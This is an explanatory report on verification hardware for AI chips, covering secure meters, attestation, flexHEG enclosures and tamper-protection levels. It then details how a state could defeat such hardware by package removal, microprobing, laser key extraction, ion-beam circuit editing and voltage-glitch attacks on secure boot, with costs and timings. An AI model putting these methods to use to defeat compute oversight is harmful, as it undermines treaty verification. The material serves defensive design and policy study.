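# Physical Tampering by States Against Verification Hardware on AI Chips

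## What verification hardware on an AI chip does, and who would attack it

Verification hardware for AI chips is a proposed class of circuits that would report or restrict what the chips compute. Its most ambitious use would be verifying treaties. If two states agreed to limit the training of very capable AI models, each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would want foreign inspectors to read its models and code. A small trusted device in or beside every AI chip could report a few agreed facts and keep the rest private. However, the state under inspection would own the chips, so it could open them, probe them, interfere with them while they ran, or swap them for doctored copies.

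A chip's verification block is the circuits and firmware (low-level code stored in a device) that measure, report or limit the chip's use. The host state is the state that physically holds the chips and whose compliance is in question. The inspecting side is the other parties to the agreement, or a body that acts for them.

Verification proposals focus on chips because chips are hard to copy. Data and algorithms cross borders easily, but someone has to manufacture, ship, power and cool a chip, and very few companies make high-end AI chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules could cover them without affecting other computing.

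### From the meter to the signature

A treaty might require each party to declare any training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold at which US Executive Order 14110 once required companies to report to the federal government. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, based on the figure in Petrie and Aarne's *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). At that rate, a single H100 would take about 1,600 years to reach the threshold. Real training runs spread the work over thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the inspecting side would have to add up many small reports.

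Each report starts with a reading from a meter. AI chips already have performance counters, which tally arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic to other chips, and which engineers use for debugging. The user can reset these counters, so they are worthless as evidence. A secure meter would count the same things, but the user could not reset it. It might simply count clock cycles, which are easy to track and are a fair proxy for the number of operations in a training run.

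The total also has to survive a power cut, or the host state could erase it by unplugging the chip. A monotonic counter, a stored value that can rise but never fall, prevents this. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is slow and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. If an attacker could disable the capacitor, each well-timed power cut might erase up to an hour of work from the record.

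The verification block also needs a protected real-time clock, because a treaty relies on calendar time and many chips track only the time since they started up. Real-time clocks drift with temperature and supply voltage, and an attacker can exploit the drift. If the clock runs slow, a three-month permission lasts longer than three months.

The chip then signs the report. It has already generated a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays inside the chip, and the public key is placed in a registry before any measuring begins. The chip computes a signature from the report and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but producing it should require the private key. A signed statement about a device's identity, or about the software and settings it is running, is called an attestation. Its trustworthiness depends on the root of trust, the component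 that holds the keys and the start-up code.

The inspecting side checks the signature to confirm that a particular registered chip issued the report and that nobody has altered it since. The count in the report could still be false, because the signing module signs whatever number it receives.

An attacker who can reset the meter gets a genuine signature on a false count, and the inspecting side sees nothing wrong. But the attacker has to repeat this on every chip whose work it wants to hide. A stolen private key is more useful, because any computer that has it can sign reports in the chip's name while the chip does other work in another location. O'Gara and colleagues make this point about location checks, where the owner could load the key into a second chip at the approved site and have that chip respond.

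Some proposals would also have the chip enforce a limit. Under offline licensing, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, a signed digital token good for a set amount of work. When that work is done, the chip slows down or stops. The chip checks the issuer's signature on each licence and refuses any that names another device or carries an old serial number. An attacker could get around the limit without falsifying any report. It could replace the issuer's public key in the chip's memory with its own and sign its own licences, disable the circuit that slows the chip, or use fault injection, a precisely timed electrical or other disturbance, to make the chip accept a bad signature.

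The number of chips an attacker has to break depends on the rule it wants to evade. To hide the operations of a large training run, it must corrupt thousands of meters. A cap on the number of chips that may work together is easier to evade. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could pass averaged training updates between supposedly separate clusters. The attacker could then afford an expensive attack on each chip because it would need to attack so few.

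### Circuits in the chip, or a box around it

Designers can put a verification block on the same piece of silicon as the AI processor. Signals that never leave the chip are much harder to intercept or alter, and an attacker would probably need a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits material finely enough to edit a circuit. The factory would also print the block as part of every chip, so nobody could divert a batch before it was added.

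The drawback is that such changes would take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne guess that getting them into all the leading designs would take one to four years, then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier use. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work. A block deeply integrated into a proprietary chip is also hard for a foreign government to audit, and the host state will want to know that the block contains no hidden surveillance function or off switch.

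The other main design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, described in a series of reports for the British research agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) outlines a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, much smaller chip, the guarantee processor. Ideally this processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and reads the data and instructions that pass in either direction. It runs whatever checks the parties have agreed on and signs the result. For instance, it could certify that training a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. The design would be open source so that all parties could examine it.

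The enclosure protects both the AI chip and its guarantee processor. If it detects an intrusion, it wipes their secret keys. In one optional version, it also blows many microscopic fuses on the AI chip, which permanently disables the chip. The parties could also require every guarantee processor either to install an approved update at set intervals, say every three months, or to block its AI chip from running.

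Developers can add a flexHEG without waiting for a new generation of AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising route for outside developers is the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which a third party could redesign. But a part added later is easier to separate from the chip it monitors, so a retrofitted design depends more on its enclosure than an integrated one does.

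### Degrees of tamper protection

Engineers use several similar terms for protection against tampering, and the differences between them matter for treaties. The definitions here follow O'Gara and colleagues.

A tamper-resistant device makes an attack too expensive for some attackers, though not for all the relevant ones. A tamper-evident device may not stop an attack, but it lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that one has happened. A tamper-responsive (or "tamper-respondent") device detects tampering and acts, for example by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure. One product can have all three properties.

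They reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the capability and budget to defeat. Petrie and colleagues use the term more loosely, calling the flexHEG enclosure tamper-proof throughout their overview. Yet in the companion volume, Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that nation-state attackers can probably compromise the best enclosures available today, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. Against a state, then, "tamper-proof" is a goal, and a treaty could not specify an existing enclosure that meets it.

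### When the owner is the attacker

Verification hardware on an AI chip has to resist tampering by the chip's legitimate owner, whereas most chip security protects the owner from someone else. A bank card, for example, is designed to resist a thief, and a cloud server keeps one customer's data from another. A host state has the chips for years, in its own buildings and with its own maintenance staff, and can ruin as many as it can spare while learning how they work.

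Existing products are poorly suited to this situation. Nvidia's confidential computing feature, for example, relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep data and code safe from the machine's own operator. But Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim the feature could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Much of the research literature deals with smart cards and small controllers, which have little in common with a chip that gives off as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

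Some commercial products are designed to resist attacks by their own buyers. Intel, for example, sells server processors with some functions locked until the customer pays for a licence. A state would spend more to break a treaty limit than a customer would to break that lock, because the state might gain a military advantage, while the customer would only save some money.

Attackers also differ in how much they fear discovery. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) distinguishes three settings, and O'Gara and colleagues adopt the same scheme. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but need to keep the attack secret. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care whether they are discovered.

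Petrie and Aarne class a company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary. Such a company would have trouble staffing the effort, since any employee who knows about the cheating might report it, though dozens of people at Volkswagen helped engineer its cars to cheat on emissions tests. A state that secretly breaks a treaty is also a covert adversary, but with perhaps hundreds of specialists and much more practice at keeping secrets. It may also have helped design or manufacture the verification hardware, and could have planted a weakness in it. If the state openly abandons the treaty, it becomes an overt adversary and can assign thousands of experts to attacking the hardware without hiding them.

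### Checking the past and binding the future

How much protection a treaty needs depends on whether the adversary is covert or overt. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper evidence is enough if the aim is only to verify how chips have been used. A covert state loses its main advantage once an inspector finds a broken enclosure. It may have the tools to open the enclosure, but it must also avoid leaving a trace, and do so on enough chips to be worth the effort. Inspectors who examine a random sample do not have to catch every case.

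The argument is sound, but it assumes that inspectors can reach the chips and that detecting tampering late is still useful. According to Petrie and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia chips in 56 days. A yearly inspection could easily come after a forbidden training run of that length had finished and the host state already had the model. Petrie and Aarne suggest shortening the delay by having each chip frequently signal that all is well. The inspecting side would then investigate any chip that stopped signaling.

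Enforcing a limit on future use is much harder. Once a state has announced that it is leaving the agreement, the inspecting side learns nothing new from a broken seal, and the state still has the chips. Erasing the chips' signing keys would stop the state from forging reports, but it no longer wants to send any. It can still compute on the chips unless they are designed not to run without the keys. To work against a state that tampers openly, the tamper response has to permanently disable the chip before the attacker can disable the response.

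In the same report's development plan, Petrie and Aarne call first for a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready within one to three years. They would leave a highly secure responsive enclosure, able to withstand a state attacking openly, to a separate project if promising approaches emerge. They suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether such an enclosure is feasible.

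They also argue that the hardware need not be unbreakable, only hard enough to defeat that most states would not find it worthwhile. That seems right in principle, but their precedent is a poor one. They credit the Biological Weapons Convention with making secret violations harder through impromptu inspections, but the convention has no verification system of its own, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining it. If anything, the case suggests that a determined state will spend heavily on cheating when it thinks discovery is unlikely.

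### What exists in late 2026

The closest thing to verification hardware now in use is software that checks where chips are. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Customers use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. It is free for them, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region already had to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status.

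According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence estimates location from server telemetry (the status data that machines send out) and communications latency. Latency checks generally work by having a server at a known place send the chip a challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. An operator who delays the reply only makes the location less certain, which a regulator can treat as suspicious. However, the operator can make a chip seem somewhat nearer than it is by using a private line that is faster than the regulator assumed.

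The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version's central provision. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip to a forbidden destination. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic visits to the customer's site. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the choices as inspections, location signals and company attestations, meaning a firm's own assurances rather than a signed message from a device. The department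 could therefore satisfy the law without requiring new circuitry on chips.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random, and that a company warned of a visit can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. This is a strong objection, and it doesn't depend on legal expertise. The Semiconductor Industry Association has a different complaint. In March 2026 it called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a co-sponsor in the House, has since said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking.

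In November the Chip Security Act was a candidate for inclusion in the annual defence act. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills on advanced chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence act, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The article does not list the bills. As of 3 December, the Chip Security Act was still a proposal.

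Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act both serve one country's export rules rather than a treaty, and they are aimed at smugglers and careless resellers. Both focus mainly on where a chip is, whereas verifying a treaty on AI training would also require knowing what the chip had computed. Fleet Intelligence is software that the customer installs, and it adds no physical barrier around the chip, so a host state trying to defeat it would face only the protection already built into the hardware.

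## Opening the package: imaging, probing and editing the circuit

A host state can physically attack a verification block with the tools chipmakers use for failure analysis, the work of finding out why a chip has failed. Engineers doing this work open a chip, look at its circuits, measure signals inside it and sometimes rewire it, and attackers have used all of these techniques. Security engineers call an attack invasive if it touches or cuts the circuit, and semi-invasive if it opens the package but leaves the circuit intact.

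The attacker may want to read a secret stored in the chip, such as a signing key, or to change the circuit, for instance so that a meter stops counting. A stolen key can be useful even if extracting it destroys the chip, but a changed circuit is useful only if the chip still works.

### Removing the package and mapping the layers

Many chips come sealed in epoxy, which strong acid dissolves. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, treats this step, known as decapping, as routine. If done carefully, it leaves a bare chip that still runs. Large processors can be easier to reach when they come in a flip-chip package. The wiring side of the silicon then faces the circuit board and the back faces the cooler, so an attacker may only need to remove the cooler.

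To image a chip, a laboratory grinds or etches it away layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope, and uses software to reconstruct the circuit. This destroys the chip, but all chips of one design share a layout, so a few are enough. Anderson writes that anyone can now rent the equipment and buy the software, and that skilled reverse engineers are the scarce resource. Commercial laboratories do this work for companies that suspect a competitor of infringing their patents, and defenders can use imaging to look for hidden circuits.

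The resulting map shows where the meter, the key memory and the signature check are. It also reveals any data the factory built into the wiring (mask ROM). *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) points out that video game enthusiasts read old game chips this way. Most other memory holds its data as voltages, trapped charge or very small changes in the material, so a picture of the layout does not reveal a key stored there.

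### Needles and sensor meshes

A microprobe is a fine needle that touches a wire inside a chip, which must keep running throughout the attack. Attackers can buy a second-hand probing station, a microscope with micromanipulators that hold the needles. They usually probe the bus, the set of wires that carries data between the processor and its memory. Unless the chip disguises its computations, a recording from a single bus wire can be enough to reconstruct its cryptographic key.

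In 1995 the chipmaker STM introduced a sensor wire that zigzags across the top of a smartcard chip to protect it from tampering. If someone cuts or shorts the wire, the chip detects this when it next powers up and overwrites its keys. Later versions use several wires that carry real signals.

Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small security consultancy, got past such a mesh on an Infineon security chip of a kind that many personal computers use to protect encryption keys. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) gives the chip's feature size as smaller than 220 nanometres (nm). The chip had three layers of metal in the areas of interest, with the mesh as a fourth. He used a focused ion beam (FIB) to reach the wires under the mesh and read the data through needles.

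The project took six months. According to IOActive's *Blackhat TPM Talk Follow-up* (2011), four of those months went to problems that any chip of that scale would pose, such as powering it inside the FIB's chamber and cutting metal without causing short circuits, and the analysis took about two. Route Fifty's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) put the commercial cost of the reverse engineering at about $200,000 and reported that Tarnovsky could by then get into another such chip in six or seven hours. He also used up many chips and needles and paid $350 an hour for electron microscope time, according to Dark Reading's *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*.

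One expert with rented equipment was able to defeat a leading commercial product, and a state could employ many such people. The mesh could have been stronger, though. IOActive lists the lack of any penalty for opening it among the chip's faults, so the case does not show that every mesh is useless.

### Reading through the back of the silicon

Metal layers cover the front of a modern chip, so engineers examine its transistors from behind, through the silicon, which is transparent to infrared light with a wavelength above about one micrometre. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that failure-analysis laboratories around the world have the equipment to do this.

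In optical probing, an attacker shines a laser through the back of the chip onto a transistor. The voltage there slightly alters the reflected light, so the attacker can infer the voltage from the reflection. Because the change is faint, the attacker usually has to repeat the same operation many times and combine the measurements.

Lohrke and Tajik reported the first attack of this kind on a secure chip, targeting their own test circuit on a 60 nm FPGA, a type of chip whose circuit the customer configures after buying it. Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues (2017), in *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, then attacked a commercial security feature. Customers can encrypt the file that configures an FPGA, and the chip decrypts it internally. The group read the decrypted data from inside a 28 nm chip in less than ten working days, without preparing the chip or knowing its hardware design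 in advance. Their optical resolution was about one micrometre, some 35 times the nominal feature size, which was enough because an attacker only needs to separate one signal from its neighbours, not see individual transistors.

Manufacturers can hinder optical probing by limiting how often a chip may restart, which stops the attacker from repeating the measurement. But some attacks need no restarts. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) describes varying the supply voltage at a known frequency, so that even unchanging values show up in the reflected light. The attack in *Leakback CRC* exploits a reliability feature in AMD's 7-Series FPGAs that periodically rereads the configuration memory to check for errors, which gives the attacker another chance to measure the data each time.

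In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues extracted a 256-bit key with only one measurement from a 20 nm Xilinx Ultrascale FPGA that had defences against earlier attacks. The key was in a small battery-backed memory, which designers consider safer than permanent fuses because the chip can erase it on detecting tampering. However, the chip has to be on to do that, and the attackers left everything off except the battery supply.

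Each bit of this memory consists of two small circuits that hold each other in one of two states. When the laser warms a transistor that is switched on, the heat produces a tiny voltage, and slightly more current leaks from the battery. Warming a transistor that is off doesn't do this. The attackers moved the laser across the memory and plotted the current at every point. A stored 1 and a stored 0 gave opposite patterns, and the attackers' software read all seven test keys correctly.

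Finding the memory and working out the order of the bits took about seven hours, and extracting each key then took less than 15 minutes. Lohrke and colleagues could rent the setup, with an operator, for $300 an hour, so they put the cost at $2,100 to develop the attack and about $75 per key. The attack did not damage the chip. They also built a protective circuit that adds random noise to the battery current, and its stronger setting hid the pattern completely.

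### The ion beam as microscope and editor

A focused ion beam (FIB) tool fires a narrow beam of charged atoms, usually gallium, at a chip. At low current it works as a microscope, and at higher current it mills material away. With the right gases it can also deposit tungsten or platinum as new wiring, or silicon dioxide as insulation, as the testing company EAG (2020) explains.

Zonenberg and colleagues used a FIB as a microscope on the RP2350, a cheap 40 nm microcontroller from Raspberry Pi, which had offered a bounty for extracting the chip's secrets. The chip stores keys in antifuses, thin insulating barriers that a high voltage permanently breaks down to record a 1. The damage is too small to see with a scanning electron microscope, and suppliers had advertised antifuses as virtually unreadable. Imaging each bit of a 256-bit key with a more powerful type of electron microscope would have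 cost more than half a million dollars.

The group instead polished the chip down to its lowest metal layer and scanned what remained with the ion beam, which charges each contact it hits. A contact looks bright if its antifuse has broken down, because the charge drains away, and dark if the antifuse is intact. The group first took three days and used two test chips to learn how the memory was arranged. After that, reading a key took one target chip, a day of preparation and a few hours on the FIB. A FIB costs several hundred thousand dollars, but universities rent them out for around $200 an hour, or about twice that with an operator.

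The method destroys the chip. It reads antifuses in pairs and reveals only whether at least one of the two holds a 1. But designers often leave one antifuse in each pair blank, and then the attacker can recover the whole key.

Circuit editing is more demanding because the chip has to run afterwards. Chipmakers do it to test a correction before they pay for new manufacturing masks. When Intel demonstrated its 80486 processor in April 1989, every chip on stage had undergone a major FIB edit and would not have worked without it, according to *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit*. Akerson (2023), who works for the toolmaker Thermo Fisher, writes in *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* that edited chips can serve as working prototypes for software teams and even for customers' designers. He also warns that even experts sometimes fail.

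The operator uses the chip's design files to navigate the circuit. Most attackers would not have these files and would have to reconstruct the relevant area by imaging. But a host state that had insisted on auditing the verification block before accepting it might already have them.

### What changes with an AI accelerator

All of these targets were much simpler than an AI accelerator. The most advanced used a 20 nm process, whereas Nvidia's H100 uses a 4 nm-generation process.

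*Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) argues that at 7 nm and below, optical tools can hardly distinguish individual gates, because diffraction limits how tightly light can focus. The physics is right, but larger circuits on the same chip may still be readable. The memory cells that Lohrke and colleagues read were about 3 micrometres across, roughly ten times as wide as they had expected on a 20 nm chip. They suspected that the designers had made the cells large for reliability and low power consumption. With a recent high-resolution lens, they expected to be able to read cells down to about 0.47 micrometres. If designers keep making key memory that much larger than ordinary memory, the attack could work down to 5 nm, though Lohrke and colleagues cautioned that newer transistor shapes might respond differently. By the same estimate, an ordinary memory cell was already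 too small to read at 20 nm. Designers can therefore make this attack much harder by storing keys in small cells, but not just by moving to a newer process.

More metal layers make a chip harder to probe or edit from the front. The Infineon chip had three under its mesh. Most high-performance processors have more than ten, with most of the local wiring at the bottom, according to *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, so an attacker would probably work from the back on chips like the H100.

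AI accelerators also carry stacks of memory beside the processor, and some split the processor itself into chiplets, which are separate pieces of silicon joined in one package. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* that the metal layers and vertical connections in a stack can shield a circuit from many physical attacks.

Putting the verification block on its own chiplet can make probing easier, because its signals must cross to another piece of silicon. Pay-TV companies once put a separate cryptographic chip next to the main processor inside a subscriber card, and pirates tapped the wire between them. The guarantee processor in a flexHEG would face the same problem once someone had opened its enclosure. Knechtel and colleagues regard future physical attacks on chiplet-based AI systems as realistic, although most attacks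 demonstrated on AI systems so far have targeted ordinary single-chip processors.

The biggest obstacle for optical attacks is backside power delivery, which moves the power wiring to the back of the chip, so that metal covers the transistors on both sides. TSMC introduces it with its A16 process, and Intel calls its version PowerVia, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. *Die-Level Defect Localization of Super Power Rail Using Dynamic Lock-In Thermography* reports that laser stimulation and photon emission (detecting the faint light that transistors give off) are no longer viable on A16 chips. The attacks on the 28 nm and 20 nm FPGAs would fail on these chips in their published form. They remain relevant to the H100, which has no power wiring on its back.

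But chipmakers still have to debug these chips, so they are paying to develop new methods. Intel had to redevelop many of its debugging methods for PowerVia. As a test, its designers secretly planted errors in a trial chip, and the validation team found them, according to I-Connect007's *With PowerVia, Intel Achieves a Chipmaking Breakthrough*. *Failure Analysis of a 2nm device with BSPDN Architecture* (Ke, Tsai and Lin, 2025), a poster from TSMC and Thermo Fisher staff, covers probing an A16 chip with an electron beam. *E-Beaming Probing and E-beam-Assisted Devices Alteration (EADA) for Fault Isolation* (Huening, Tong and colleagues, 2024) covers Intel engineers' work on electron beams that can disturb a circuit as well as read it. Semiconductor Engineering reported that researchers at Nvidia and the X-ray company Sigray have turned to X-rays, which pass through the metal.

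An attacker would find these tools harder to use than a chipmaker does. Some of them locate a faulty region by its heat, which is far too coarse for reading a key. An electron beam needs a clear line of sight, so the operator first has to cut holes with a FIB without breaking anything the chip needs to run. The chip must then operate in a vacuum, where it is hard to cool. Chipmakers also have test patterns, design files and plenty of spare chips, while a host state would have only the spare chips and perhaps the design files. Backside power probably gives the inspecting side some years of extra protection against live reading, but this will shrink as the new tools improve and spread.

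The metal gives much less protection to a memory that keeps its contents without power, because an attacker willing to sacrifice the chip can remove it. *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025) describes a new way to strip a chip through its backside power layers. Laboratories can then place needles on individual transistors, a technique called nanoprobing. Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* reports that the technique raised the success rate of physical failure analysis from under 5% to over 90% at the most advanced nodes. That figure comes from a seller and measures success in finding defects, not in reading stored data. Still, Zonenberg and colleagues say that sufficiently precise nanoprobing will always be able to read an antifuse, though slowly and one bit at a time.

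### Does a process below 7 nm defeat the ion beam?

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across an AI chip. Each would control an essential operation, such as routing data, and stop performing it without a recent licence. Petrie argues that circuit editing would be difficult partly because AI chips made on processes below 7 nm have features too small for most common focused ion beam (FIB) tools, such as those that use gallium. To support this, Petrie cites a study of FIB limitations at the 14 nm node.

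Thermo Fisher's 2022 datasheet, *Centrios HX Circuit Edit System*, describes a focused ion beam (FIB) tool built to edit chips from the front or the back, with an image resolution of 2.5 nm. The company markets it for "sub 7nm" semiconductors. A company vice president told R&D World that the tool can open windows in metal that blocks access to the circuits.

These are a seller's claims, and a machine that can image a 2.5 nm detail cannot necessarily cut one. But "7 nm" is also misleading, because it names a generation of technology. TSMC's 7 nm process spaces its closest wires about 40 nm apart. According to Anderson's textbook, a FIB can deposit material with a precision of a few tens of nanometres, which would make editing at that spacing difficult but not hopeless. Petrie's claim is reasonable for the machines that universities rent out by the hour but doubtful for the ones that chipmakers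 buy. A host state would try to get one of the chipmakers' machines, so a treaty should not count on small features to prevent editing.

A much better argument is that the attack would require thousands of edits. Petrie calculates that 10,000 security blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100-sized chip. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the neighbouring logic. Suppose that takes 5,000 edits, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success, and that any failure ruins the chip. The chance of ending up with a working chip is then 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%.

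That calculation assumes each block needs its own edit. If all the blocks depended on one reset wire or test signal, an attacker might disable them together. Petrie's design treats everything outside a block as untrusted, which is the right principle, but auditors would have to confirm that the finished layout follows it. Petrie designs mainly against a secret non-state project with about $1 billion, and treats defending against a state that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal. An attacker might need only a few edits to defeat a simpler verification block with one meter and one signing module.

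### Keys to steal and circuits to change

The value of a key extracted from a destroyed chip depends on how many other chips share it. Pay-TV cards often had one universal key, so pirates who broke a single card could make any number of counterfeits, whereas breaking a bank card exposes only one account. If a manufacturer put the same signing key in every verification block, a host state could benefit from extracting it even if that meant ruining hundreds of chips. Manufacturers do sometimes share keys this way. Lohrke and colleagues note that all Ultrascale FPGAs contain the same built-in key, which protects the keys that customers load.

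If every chip has its own key, destructive reading is of little use to the host state, because the chip whose key it learns can no longer compute and so has no work left to hide. The state might still use the key to pass off an ordinary computer as a genuine chip, which would matter if other verification blocks accepted that computer's signatures. To hide a chip's work with forged reports, the state needs a method that leaves the chip running, as the thermal laser attack did.

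A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives the key afresh at each start-up by measuring tiny manufacturing variations, and nothing secret remains in the chip when the power is off. This does not fully protect the key. Lohrke and colleagues expected that a laser could read one common type of PUF if the attacker could halt the chip at the right moment, though they did not demonstrate it.

Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip. The licence issuer keeps the private key elsewhere, and the factory builds only the public key into each security block's wiring. An attacker who images the chip and reads that key still cannot sign licences.

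The attacker can still target the circuit that checks the licence. It can practise the edit on chips it is willing to destroy, but it then has to repeat the edit on every chip it wants to use, and each of those chips has to work afterwards.

Public keys are also not enough for a chip that reports its own usage, because it needs a private key to sign the report. Petrie's backup designs, meant for use if public-key cryptography fails, also store secrets on the chip, in antifuses. The RP2350 attack suggests that antifuses don't protect secrets well. But as long as each block's secret is unique, an attacker who destroys a chip by polishing it away to read its secrets can't use them to license other chips.

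## Fault injection against security checks

In fault injection, an attacker briefly disturbs a running chip to cause a single error that the attacker can exploit. The chip usually survives, whereas reading a key with an ion beam can destroy it. Fault injection also doesn't require the rare skill needed to edit a circuit, and the chip's package can often stay closed. In one well-documented case, the equipment cost about $42.

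### How a disturbance defeats a check

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. At each tick, the processor's circuits store the results of the previous step, so every signal has to arrive before the tick. A drop in supply voltage slows the transistors, and if a signal arrives late as a result, the chip stores a wrong value and keeps computing with it. The result may be a wrong number, a write to memory that never happens, or a skipped instruction. Lu (2019), in *Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching*, used this effect to choose which code to attack, and broke into a security-hardened consumer device with low-cost open hardware.

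The most valuable target is often secure boot, in which a chip checks at start-up that the manufacturer signed its firmware. The chip first runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in its read-only memory, the boot ROM. This program loads the next piece of firmware, typically from a separate memory chip that anyone with the circuit board can rewrite, and checks the firmware's signature. If the signature is valid, the chip runs that firmware, which checks the next piece in turn. Otherwise, the chip stops.

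Even if the cryptography is flawless, the processor still has to act on the result of a signature check. It often does this with a single instruction that jumps to code that stops the chip if the check failed. If a fault makes the processor skip that jump, it continues as though the signature were valid, so the attacker doesn't need to forge one. A host state that did this to a verification block could load its own metering firmware, which would report whatever total the state chose and sign it with the chip's real key. The manufacturer would have trouble fixing the flaw afterwards because a software update cannot rewrite the boot ROM.

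### Voltage, clock, electromagnetic and laser faults

Voltage glitching is usually the cheapest method. The attacker briefly shorts a supply line to ground or sends false commands to the regulator that sets the voltage. Both require access to the circuit board but not to the silicon. The pulse reaches everything on that supply line, so the attacker can control its timing much better than its location. Success also depends on small details of the code. The 2021 survey *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* describes an attack on a Xilinx chip that produced a useful fault in 0.01% of attempts on one kind of memory-load instruction and 0.27% on another.

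In clock glitching, the attacker supplies an extra clock tick too early, so the circuits store their results before the results are ready. The electronics are simple and the timing can be very precise, but the attack requires a chip that accepts an external clock signal. Large processors usually generate their fast clock internally, which gives the attacker less control over it.

An electromagnetic attack uses a small coil held close to the chip. A pulse through the coil induces currents in the wiring beneath it without electrical contact, and mainly disturbs one region. The attacker has to search for the right position as well as the right moment, and on a large processor would probably have to remove the cooler first.

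A laser is the most precise of these tools. A focused infrared pulse through the back of the silicon can upset a small group of transistors, but the attacker must expose the silicon and needs a microscope and an accurate positioning stage. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) notes that laser and electromagnetic methods require more sophisticated equipment than voltage glitching. Backside power wiring, which blocks optical probing, should also obstruct a laser, but it would not stop a voltage glitch on the supply line.

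A host state could afford any of these methods, but it would need the more precise ones mainly where the cheap one failed, for instance because a detector was monitoring the supply voltage.

### An Nvidia chip for cars

*The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* reports an attack on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia system-on-chip (most of a computer on one piece of silicon) that Tesla used in its Autopilot and Mercedes-Benz in its infotainment system. The attack shows that a forgotten feature can make a carefully designed chip vulnerable. The Tegra X2 dates from 2016, however, so the result is weak evidence about Nvidia's current products.

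The researchers found that the boot ROM contained a hidden second boot mode, which Nvidia used for testing. In this mode the chip accepted a program over a serial cable and ran it with the highest privileges, without checking its signature. Nvidia disabled the mode in chips for sale by setting permanent fuses. But the boot ROM used a few ordinary instructions to read the fuses and select the boot mode, and a voltage glitch could make it select the test mode anyway, which let the researchers bypass the signature check.

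They removed some of the capacitors that steady the supply voltage, attached a transistor to short the line, and controlled it with a readily available development board. Their first two successes came after roughly eight hours of automated trial and error. Once they narrowed down the timing, the attack worked within ten seconds, and usually within two.

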